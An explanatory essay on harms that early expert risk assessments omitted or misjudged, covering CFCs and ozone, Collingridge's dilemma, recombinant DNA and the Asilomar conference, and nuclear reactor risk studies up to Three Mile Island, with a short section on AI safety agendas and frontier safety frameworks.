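# Risks that early expert assessments of new technologies left out but that later mattered most

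## What it means for a risk assessment to leave a risk out

Governments and companies often ask specialists what could go wrong with a new technology. The specialists publish a list of dangers, and engineers, regulators and buyers act on it. Some harms that later proved serious were never on the list. People who study risk have tried for decades to work out why, and whether anyone could predict what the next list will leave out.

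Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are a standard example. In 1930 the US Bureau of Mines tested one of them, dichlorodifluoromethane, as a refrigerant for homes, shops and public buildings. Most refrigerants of the day were flammable, poisonous or both. The developers wanted something safer, so health and explosion hazards got most of the attention, as Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) explained in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*. The gas did well in the tests and went on sale partly because of them. The testers were right about its toxicity. In figures collected by Calm (1996) in *The Toxicity of Refrigerants*, the concentration that kills half of a group of rats in four hours is 760,000 parts per million for dichlorodifluoromethane and roughly 2,000 to 4,000 for ammonia. The harm was to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to *The Precautionary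 Principle and the Environment*, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy it.

A hazard is anything that can do damage. Risk combines how likely the damage is with how bad it would be, and harm is damage that has happened. Ammonia in a cooling system, for example, is a hazard. The risk depends on how often the pipes leak, how much gas escapes and who is in the room. If a leak poisons a maintenance worker, the poisoning is a harm.

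"Expert assessment" here means a published judgement by recognised specialists of what could go wrong with a technology, made while it was still new. This includes the Bureau of Mines study but excludes unpublished company memoranda and reviews written after forty years of use, though both can help show what people knew and when. Every assessment has a scope, which is the set of harms, causes and affected people that the assessors agree to consider. The scope is sometimes clear from the title, as in the 1941 report on a related refrigerant by the American testing company Underwriters Laboratories, *Comparative Life, Fire, and Explosion Hazards of Trifluorotrichloroethane ("Freon-113")*.

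### Four kinds of omission

An assessment can omit a risk or give it too little weight in four ways. Each leaves different evidence in the documents.

| Kind | What happened | What the documents show | What people could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded risk | The assessors knew of the risk and deliberately put it outside the scope | A passage in the assessment, its terms of reference or its minutes that sets the risk aside | Widen the scope, or see that someone else takes the risk on |
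| Neglected risk | Somebody named the risk at the time, but nobody measured it, funded work on it or acted on it | A dated description of the risk, with no experiment, budget or rule to match | Follow up the warning |
| Underestimated risk | The assessors considered the risk but gave it too low a probability or severity | A figure or grade that later experience contradicts | Check the assumptions and data behind the estimate |
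| Unknown risk | As far as anyone can tell, nobody had described the risk | A search of the period's literature that turns up nothing | Keep safety margins, watch for surprises, stay able to change course |

Exclusions are the easiest to prove because assessors often announce them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) confined *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The researchers said they narrowed the scope to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. Dividing the work this way is fine unless the other body never does its share or readers mistake the shorter list for a complete one.

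Telling a neglected risk from an unknown one is harder, since the search has to go beyond what the assessors had read. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, separates events that nobody could have described from events that surprised only the people in charge. A third category covers events that analysts considered but dismissed as too improbable. If a doctor had published a warning in a journal that the assessors never read, the risk counts as neglected, even if they were sincerely surprised later. Classifying a risk as unknown is therefore always provisional, because someone may later find an earlier warning.

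The labels in the table also depend on the date of the assessment, so the same risk can carry several of them over its history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of histories of hazards, treats mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a surprise before 1959 and as a known risk of asbestos from 1965. An assessor who overlooked it in 1950 therefore made a very different mistake from one who overlooked it in 1970.

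Underestimation is hard to check when the events are rare. A single accident does not refute an estimate of one accident in ten thousand years of operation, but three in the first few hundred years would be very hard to reconcile with it.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, makes a similar distinction in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates how often each chain of failures will occur and how much damage it will do, then adds up the results. Analysts may knowingly leave something out, such as earthquakes or accidents while a reactor is shut down. They can then extend the model to include it, or run a bounding calculation, which puts a deliberately pessimistic figure on the missing item to check whether it could make a significant difference. Neither works for a failure that nobody has thought of. The NRC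 relies on safety margins, defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough) and monitoring of operating plants to guard against those. Its two groups are not perfectly separate, because its examples of known gaps include mechanisms whose possible existence analysts have not recognised, which seem to belong with the unknown ones.

Haugen and Vinnem (2015) would reserve "black swan", the popular term for an extreme surprise, for events that were unknown to everybody. They argue that using it more widely misleads people and leads to poor risk management. An organisation that ignored a warning could use the term to present the event as a surprise.

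The ozone damage seems to have been a genuine surprise, and the European Environment Agency classifies CFCs before 1974 as a case of "ignorance". But the agency also suggests treating certain properties of a chemical, such as persistence in the environment, as warning signs in their own right. A rule against releasing large amounts of very stable gases might still have restricted CFCs without anyone understanding the chemistry of ozone. It would also have restricted harmless stable gases, and the agency accepts that excessive precaution deprives society of innovations and lines of research.

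### What "mattered most" means

Claiming that assessors missed the harm that mattered most requires ranking harms, and the ranking depends on the measure. CFCs are an example. After ministers agreed in 1989 on the need to phase out CFC production, Farman suggested in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the threat might be ending before it had killed or injured anyone, more by luck than by judgement. On that view, the missed harm caused no deaths, but its political effect was enormous, since governments wrote an international treaty to deal with it. The cost of replacing the chemicals would be another measure.

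Some losses hardly show up in figures. In Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation*, the risk researcher Andrew Maynard gives dignity and autonomy as examples of intangible things whose loss can crush people. His colleague David Guston asks who gets a technology's benefits and who bears its risks, which a single total doesn't show. Relying on what is easy to count also creates a bias. The European Environment Agency points out that the cost of preventing a harm is usually tangible, immediate and borne by somebody identifiable, while the cost of doing nothing tends to arrive later and spread over many people.

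Judging a technology also requires comparing it with what people would have used without it. For CFCs in 1930, the main alternatives were gases that were flammable or toxic. Some people are presumably alive because CFCs replaced those gases, though no one can identify them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* makes the general point that when one set of benefits and harms comes about, another set, which might have fallen on different people, does not. The benefits lost when regulators delay or ban a technology also count, although the people who would have had them rarely know it.

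From here on, a missing harm "mattered most" if it outweighed the harms the assessors listed, on a measure that the person making the claim has named, and after allowing for what would have happened without the technology. Even so, listed harms may look smaller today than unlisted ones because people took precautions only against those on the list. This alone could explain some of the apparent pattern of experts missing the harms that mattered most. Ruling it out requires evidence of how bad the listed harms would have been if everybody had ignored them, and that evidence is often weak.

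### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early assessments are bound to fail. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. Somebody must know about the present or future harm, and there must be a way to change the technology to prevent it. Collingridge thought the two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, people can still change a technology but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

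Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Seventy years later the effects were plain, but whole economies depended on cars. Collingridge called the early difficulty the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn". Control becomes difficult because technologies develop together, so changing a well-established one means changing many others that rely on it.

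Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little cost. He also advised them to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones.

Croy objects that this advice requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. He answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908, because people had eighty years of experience with cars. When knowledge is poor, he recommends that developers pursue a variety of designs, including some that are easy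 to correct.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. That work includes his point that avoiding a big mistake may not require detailed knowledge of the new technology, since knowledge of a class of similar decisions might be enough. If assessors have tended to overlook the same sorts of harm in one field after another, the next group can check for those harms from the start, while the technology is still easy to control.

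The dilemma is a good excuse for missing unknown risks and for underestimating many others. But when a risk was excluded or neglected, somebody already had at least part of the knowledge while the technology was still easy to change, and the difficulty of prediction cannot explain why nobody used that knowledge.

### Four questions for each case

Comparing technologies as different as reactors and social networks requires putting the same questions to each. For its 2001 collection the European Environment Agency asked its authors to find the dates of early warnings, trace how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs, benefits and lessons that followed. That design suits the study of warnings. A study of omissions has to start from the assessment itself:

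1. What did the assessors list?
2. Which later harm was missing or misjudged?
3. Why was it missing, and which of the four kinds of omission was it?
4. How strong is the evidence that the missing harm was large?

The 1930 assessors of CFCs listed poisoning and explosion as risks, but not damage to the ozone layer. No one is known to have described that risk before 1974, so it counts as an unknown risk, although the assessors' choice of tests also followed from the problem the new gas was meant to solve. The evidence on whether this risk mattered most is mixed. It was serious enough for governments to phase out a whole class of chemicals, but because they did, the injuries it would have caused can only be estimated.

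### AI safety agendas and frontier safety frameworks

The same questions apply to artificial intelligence, where experts are still listing the risks. An AI safety agenda is the set of problems that a research group, company or government body treats as central to making AI safe. The international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, with over 100 experts contributing, contains one of the broadest agendas. Bengio and colleagues group its risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of human control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and human autonomy). They also describe an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

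A frontier safety framework is narrower. It is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its strongest models for, and what it will do if they appear. Companies began to publish these policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The policies usually include tests for severe risks, security measures against theft of the model, safeguards on its release, and some form of accountability. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model, if given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it at every stage. Astra was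 the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards.

The frameworks also change quickly, so any claim about what one leaves out needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its own.

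## Case history: recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. The biologists who developed it in the early 1970s assessed its dangers before anyone had a practical use for it. Historians have since worked out what those biologists chose not to discuss.

### What the technique made possible

Certain bacterial enzymes cut DNA at specific points. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, found that one of them leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the hybrid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then put toad DNA into the bacteria,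 which copied it as they multiplied. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts this history. Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981, so he is partly describing his own work.

Researchers could now grow as many copies of a gene as they liked. Bacteria might also make useful products from the genes they received. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces that idea to Peter Lobban, a Stanford student who proposed in 1969 to mass-produce human hormones this way.

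The worries began with Berg's own plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human intestine. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted colleagues and gave up that part of the work. But by 1974 the new methods had made such experiments possible in many laboratories, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists asking for plasmids were planning the type of experiment Berg had abandoned.

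In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. *E. coli* can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so the new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants. The eleven signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everybody observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

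### The Asilomar conference

The signatories had also asked for an international meeting. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues organised it, and it took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* records 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar bodies abroad, and 21 journalists. Most of the scientists were doing or planning research with recombinant DNA.

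Few of the participants knew much about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked the panel that had drafted rules for plasmid work which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. Fredrickson writes that they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

The danger they considered was that an engineered microbe would escape from a laboratory and infect people or upset an ecosystem. Before the meeting, Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist and one of the organisers, had explained that this differed from the danger of driving a car because accidents in biology "are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

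The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most of the work could resume with physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and air locks, and biological barriers, which were host bacteria and plasmids unable to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Experiments with a higher estimated risk required stronger containment.

| Level of risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
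|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals, unless it makes a dangerous product | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses or from mammals | Gloves, inward airflow, hosts and plasmids that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
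| High | Adding genes that could make a microbe severely harmful | Air locks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weak hosts |

The experiments to be postponed entirely included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make something harmful.

The organisers called their risk estimates "difficult and intuitive" and expected to raise some and lower others. They put mammalian DNA, for instance, in a stricter category than DNA from fish or insects because it seemed more likely to contain undetected viruses that infect people. They asked for yearly reviews and for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, which molecular biologists did not usually study. On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the draft, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974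 letter calling for the pause.

### The American guidelines

The next day an NIH advisory committee adopted the draft as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four grades of physical containment and a separate scale for weakened hosts. The guidelines banned some experiments and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study by Grace (2015) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that NIH made compliance a condition of its grants and that scientists with other funding complied voluntarily. But Yi mentions that a UCSF team broke the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

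NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978. By then the evidence about *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, looked reassuring. Some of it was available at Asilomar, where Anderson and his colleague William Smith presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had made similar calculations, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to take them in. After a 1977 conference at Falmouth, biologists no longer saw a serious risk that K-12 could be turned into a dangerous gut pathogen.

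Discoveries about genes also eased concerns about the research. In 1977 biologists found that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA will seldom make a working animal protein. They also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, which made artificial mixtures seem less strange. Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

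### Subjects kept off the agenda

The Asilomar programme included a session on "ethical and legal concerns", where lawyers warned the scientists about liability, regulation and the public's right to a say. The meeting left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, and Grace says it did so explicitly. However, the summary statement contains no passage setting either subject aside, so the evidence for the exclusion comes from participants and historians.

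Accounts of the conference agree that the organisers deliberately excluded questions about military, industrial and medical uses, but disagree about the motive. Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again* quotes an email from the historian Susan Wright, who calls the conference "an inherently political event". She argues that it was meant to support a decision already made, that NIH would develop voluntary safety controls, and that the organisers had to exclude these questions because they would have threatened that plan. The sequence of events fits her account, since the 1974 letter had asked for an NIH committee and that committee adopted the conference draft within a day.

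The organisers' defence is that a wider agenda would have produced nothing. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) carries an account by one of the few non-scientists at the original meeting, who brought many of its leaders back after 25 years. They and the other guests, who included ethicists and social scientists, agreed that the 1975 conference had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety. This judgement is plausible, though it was made in hindsight and partly by people with reputations at stake. Even on safety alone, participants were still shouting objections when the lunch bell rang on the last day. A narrow agenda was reasonable for a meeting of three and a half days, but the organisers did not hand the excluded subjects to anyone else, which weakens their defence.

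#### Biological weapons

In a passage quoted by Wain-Hobson, Cobb says that the organisers deliberately took weapons off the agenda, but in his report on the 2025 anniversary meeting he says that the Biological Weapons Convention had apparently dealt with the problem. Both accounts can be true if the organisers dropped the subject because they trusted the treaty. It came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

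The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly built a huge weapons programme. According to *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, an organisation called Biopreparat hid the work behind civilian biotechnology, and its tasks included applying genetic engineering to weapons. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend the Asilomar conference. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that he would have improved the participants' understanding of the threat. Cobb may be right, but Meselson could hardly have exposed a secret weapons programme by attending.

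The harm so far has been much smaller than the potential harm. No one is known to have died in an attack with a genetically engineered weapon. The Soviet programme's worst known accident, an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, killed at least 66 people, but studies of the strain have found no sign of genetic engineering. Grace concluded in 2015 that recombinant DNA had not made biological warfare substantially more dangerous. Her evidence included the opinion of David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, that natural organisms remained more promising as weapons than engineered ones. This evidence gives some reassurance about the technology's first forty years, but very little about the forty that follow.

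#### Altering human genes

This risk was already known in 1975. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, describes public arguments about remaking humanity that began in the 1960s, before recombinant DNA existed. Berg heard such arguments himself at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, where students debated human engineering and behaviour control until midnight while he tried without success to turn the conversation to health hazards. Cobb takes the Sicily story from a 1978 book by the journalist John Lear.

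Participants at Asilomar received an open letter in which Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, insisted on public participation in decisions about the technology. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. According to the historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, the meeting excluded the topic of human genetic intervention and concentrated "on the means, not the ends".

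Gene therapy, which treats patients by adding genes to their cells, has since killed some of them. Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a trial in Pennsylvania in 1999. In trials in Paris and London, doctors treated 20 boys for a severe inherited immune deficiency. Five developed leukaemia and one of them died, but most of the 20 gained working immune systems. Without treatment, the disease usually kills in infancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Little is publicly known about the girls' health.

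The deaths in trials are a more ordinary harm than the one people argued about in 1971. Treatments failed in patients who were mostly already ill. The NIH committee that the 1974 letter had asked for eventually reviewed such experiments. The feared use of genetic engineering to control or breed people has not happened on any scale. The closest case is He Jiankui's editing of the twins' embryos, which most countries prohibit.

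#### Commerce and agriculture

The organisers did warn, in one sentence of the summary statement, that "serious problems may arise" in the longer term from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. They also asked for research on infectivity before anyone attempted such use, and their ten-litre limit covered the most worrying large cultures. But they did not say what the problems might be or who should deal with them, so commercial and agricultural harms are better described as neglected than as excluded.

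Commercial use was already closer than most participants knew. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974. Berg knew about it before the conference and, according to Cobb, was horrified. If the news had come out, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and engineered microbes now make most of the world's insulin.

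The harm from commercialisation is hard to measure. Yi finds that by the late 1970s critics worried less about biological safety than about how patents were affecting cooperation between laboratories. The insulin race also gave scientists a motive to break safety rules, which suggests that commerce and safety were harder to separate than the organisers' agenda implied.

Genetically modified crops led to decades of argument over food safety, labelling, seed patents and contamination of other farmers' fields. In 2016 the US National Academies found no sound evidence that the crops on sale were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. They also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers, largely because of heavy reliance on a single weedkiller. The crops have caused political and commercial harm, but so far nothing resembling a health disaster.

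### Was the escape risk a false alarm?

Measured by deaths to date, the subjects the conference excluded have mattered more than the danger it studied, simply because no recombinant microbe is known to have escaped and caused an outbreak. If containment prevented an epidemic, this comparison is unfair to the people who planned it.

Fredrickson argues that the absence of accidents should not count when judging Asilomar, since the participants could not have known about it. He is right if the question is whether they acted sensibly, but the later record is the best evidence available on whether the danger was real.

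Most of the evidence points to a false alarm, at least for the ordinary experiments. NIH loosened the rules after 1978 and the number of experiments grew enormously, but the predicted infections did not follow. Strict containment cannot explain their absence, because thousands of laboratories no longer used it. The findings about K-12 and animal genes also help explain why the infections did not occur. Some of the reassuring evidence was already available in February 1975, so the participants seem to have overestimated the risk as well as lacked information.

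This verdict does not cover all the original concerns. The safety record of E. coli K-12, a weak strain, cannot show that engineering a dangerous pathogen is safe. The conference postponed experiments of that kind, and laboratories still do them under strict containment. They also kept using weakened hosts after the rules were relaxed, so some of the protection remained.

The pause delayed research by about seven months, and afterwards some scientists had to compete for scarce high-containment laboratories. But the alarm also made laboratory work safer, which was useful whether or not the feared microbes were a real danger. Before the controversy, biologists handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth. Grace reports that Berg later named better physical safety precautions as one of the conference's most important results.

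### The 2025 anniversary meeting

Fifty years later, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers set out to widen the guest list and the agenda. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that the meeting included indigenous perspectives, artists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders" alongside the scientists and regulators.

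Research on pathogens and biological weapons was now one of five themes. Another was artificial intelligence in biotechnology, including who should control access to data. A third covered synthetic cells and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that are built from mirror images of natural molecules and might evade human and animal immune defences. The other two were the release of engineered organisms into bodies and the environment, and the public's part in deciding what biotechnology is for.

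The theme of release into the environment shows how far the technology had moved from its 1975 assessment, when precautions assumed that recombinant organisms would stay in the laboratory. Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), a report for the broadcaster NPR, includes a researcher's description of bacteria that could live in concrete and repair its cracks. Cobb writes that when somebody at the meeting asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for measuring the environmental risks of modified organisms, the answer was no.

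The broad agenda produced 27 statements, called "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. Wain-Hobson notes that Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had attended in 1975, found the meeting too diffuse and thought it lacked a clear agenda. According to Cobb, participants did not debate the engineering of human embryos. Nor did they debate gene drives, which spread a modification through a wild population and could wipe out a local species of mosquito. They also said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organisers had specifically proposed that subject.

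## Case history: nuclear power

Nuclear engineers tried to calculate their risks, while the biologists at Asilomar ranked their experiments largely by intuition. By 1975 the engineers had analyzed thousands of possible chains of failure to estimate how often a reactor core would melt and how many people would die. Their estimate has held up better for failures inside a plant than for the harm outside it.

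### How a reactor core melts

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam turns a turbine. About 100 tons of uranium sit in thin metal rods inside a steel vessel full of water. Operators can stop the splitting almost at once, but the fragments of already split atoms keep giving off heat, which starts at a few percent of full power and fades slowly. Pumps therefore have to keep water moving over the fuel long after shutdown.

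If the cooling fails, the water boils away and the fuel rods heat up. Their metal casing reacts with steam to make hydrogen, which can explode, and at about 2,800°C the fuel melts. The molten fuel can then melt through the vessel and the concrete below. The last barrier is the containment, a thick, nearly airtight building around the reactor. If it stays intact, a meltdown may harm nobody outside.

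Early regulators could not calculate how likely reactor accidents were. They required engineers to design each plant to survive a list of "design-basis accidents", which the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) at first called maximum credible accidents. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the loss of outside power as an example. A meteor strike was possible but did not count as credible. In practice, design and research focused mainly on a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes.

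A large pipe break empties the reactor quickly and the pressure collapses, so pumps that move a lot of water at low pressure can refill it. After a small leak the pressure stays high, and the plant needs different pumps that can push water in against it. A plant built for the worst pipe break could therefore be unable to replace the water lost through a much smaller one.

### From the worst case to a probability

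In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for reactor accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responded with a study known as WASH-740, which assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and containment then failed too. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also lists 43,000 injuries. The AEC polled experts on the probability of such an accident and, although some refused to give a number, settled on about one in a million for each year a reactor runs.

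A 1965 update estimated a worse toll, perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown. The AEC did not publish it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the regulator's historian, describes an attempt to soften the result with probabilities. One method yielded an estimate of at most one major accident in 500 reactor-years. Another gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff decided the estimates were useless.

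When a senator asked for the unpublished update, the AEC refused but promised a new study, which its general manager hoped would "bury" WASH-740. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published their report that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

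Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. They estimated that the most likely melt would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The worst accident they reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and had a probability of about one in a billion. They put the largest property damage at $14 billion, with a similar probability.

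### Multiplying and adding

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

When several failures must all happen to disable a system, analysts multiply their probabilities. When any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough if the numbers are small. For example, safety equipment needs both alternating and direct current. If each supply has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that a power failure disables the equipment is about two in 1,000.

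In one complete chain of failures from the study, a plant loses outside power about once in five years (0.2 per year). The backup pumps that feed the steam generators then fail with a probability of 0.00015. The probability that nobody restores outside power within about an hour is 0.2.

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or six core melts per million reactor-years.

Adding up the chains gives the risk of a melt from all causes. These are the main ones for Surry in Virginia, one of the two plants the team analysed:

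| Starting event | Core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Small leak (a hole ½ to 2 inches wide) | 20 |
| Medium leak (2 to 6 inches) | 6 |
| Loss of outside power, followed by loss of cooling | 6 |
| Failure of valves between high- and low-pressure pipes | 4 |
| Large pipe break (over 6 inches) | 3 |
| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 0.1 |

These rows add up to about 39 per million. Including the remaining chains and averaging over the two plants gives about 50 per million, which is the one-in-20,000 figure.

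Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 attempts should fail together once in a million, but the chance is far higher if the same mechanic has botched the maintenance of both. Rasmussen's team searched hard for such common causes and sometimes had to guess. If an earthquake gave each of two safety systems a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing both ranged from one in a million, for independent failures, to one in 1,000, for systems that always failed together. The team used three in 100,000 and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 in either direction.

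The Reactor Safety Study (1975) found no convincing way to estimate the risk of sabotage, so it openly excluded that risk from its total.

### The Lewis review

Critics in Congress thought the study's executive summary made the results look too certain. The NRC appointed a seven-member panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the study's method and recommended using it more widely. The panel could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had assumed that its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

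The panel blamed thin data, weak treatment of common causes and some plainly wrong statistics. It also pointed out that nobody can prove a fault tree complete, a problem that psychologists later studied in experiments. The team had reasoned, for example, that fires were unlikely to matter much. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, and operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactors down safely. The team later calculated that such fires would add about 20% to the risk of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues were still not convinced that fires and earthquakes contributed so little.

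They also disliked the summary's emphasis on early deaths. The study estimated that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people in the first year and then cause about 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. The graphs comparing reactor accidents with air crashes and hurricanes showed only the early deaths.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, an industry analysis, also judged the error bars too narrow, by a factor of 13, though it considered the estimate itself probably 12 times too high. In January 1979 the NRC said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. Critics of nuclear power suspect that risk is understated. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objected that plant risk assessments assume ageing does no damage, reactor vessels cannot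 fail and workers make fewer mistakes than they do.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from supplying water. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Water escaped for over two hours. The operators misread the situation and turned off the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation reached the public.

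Rasmussen's team had put small leaks at the top of its list before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often cite as one the experts had failed to imagine. According to *TMI-2 Reports Summary*, by the staff of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the team's report, WASH-1400, also discussed a relief valve that fails to close and the need for operators to respond correctly. But the team had studied a different make of reactor, and none of its chains of events included operators misreading an instrument and switching off pumps they needed.

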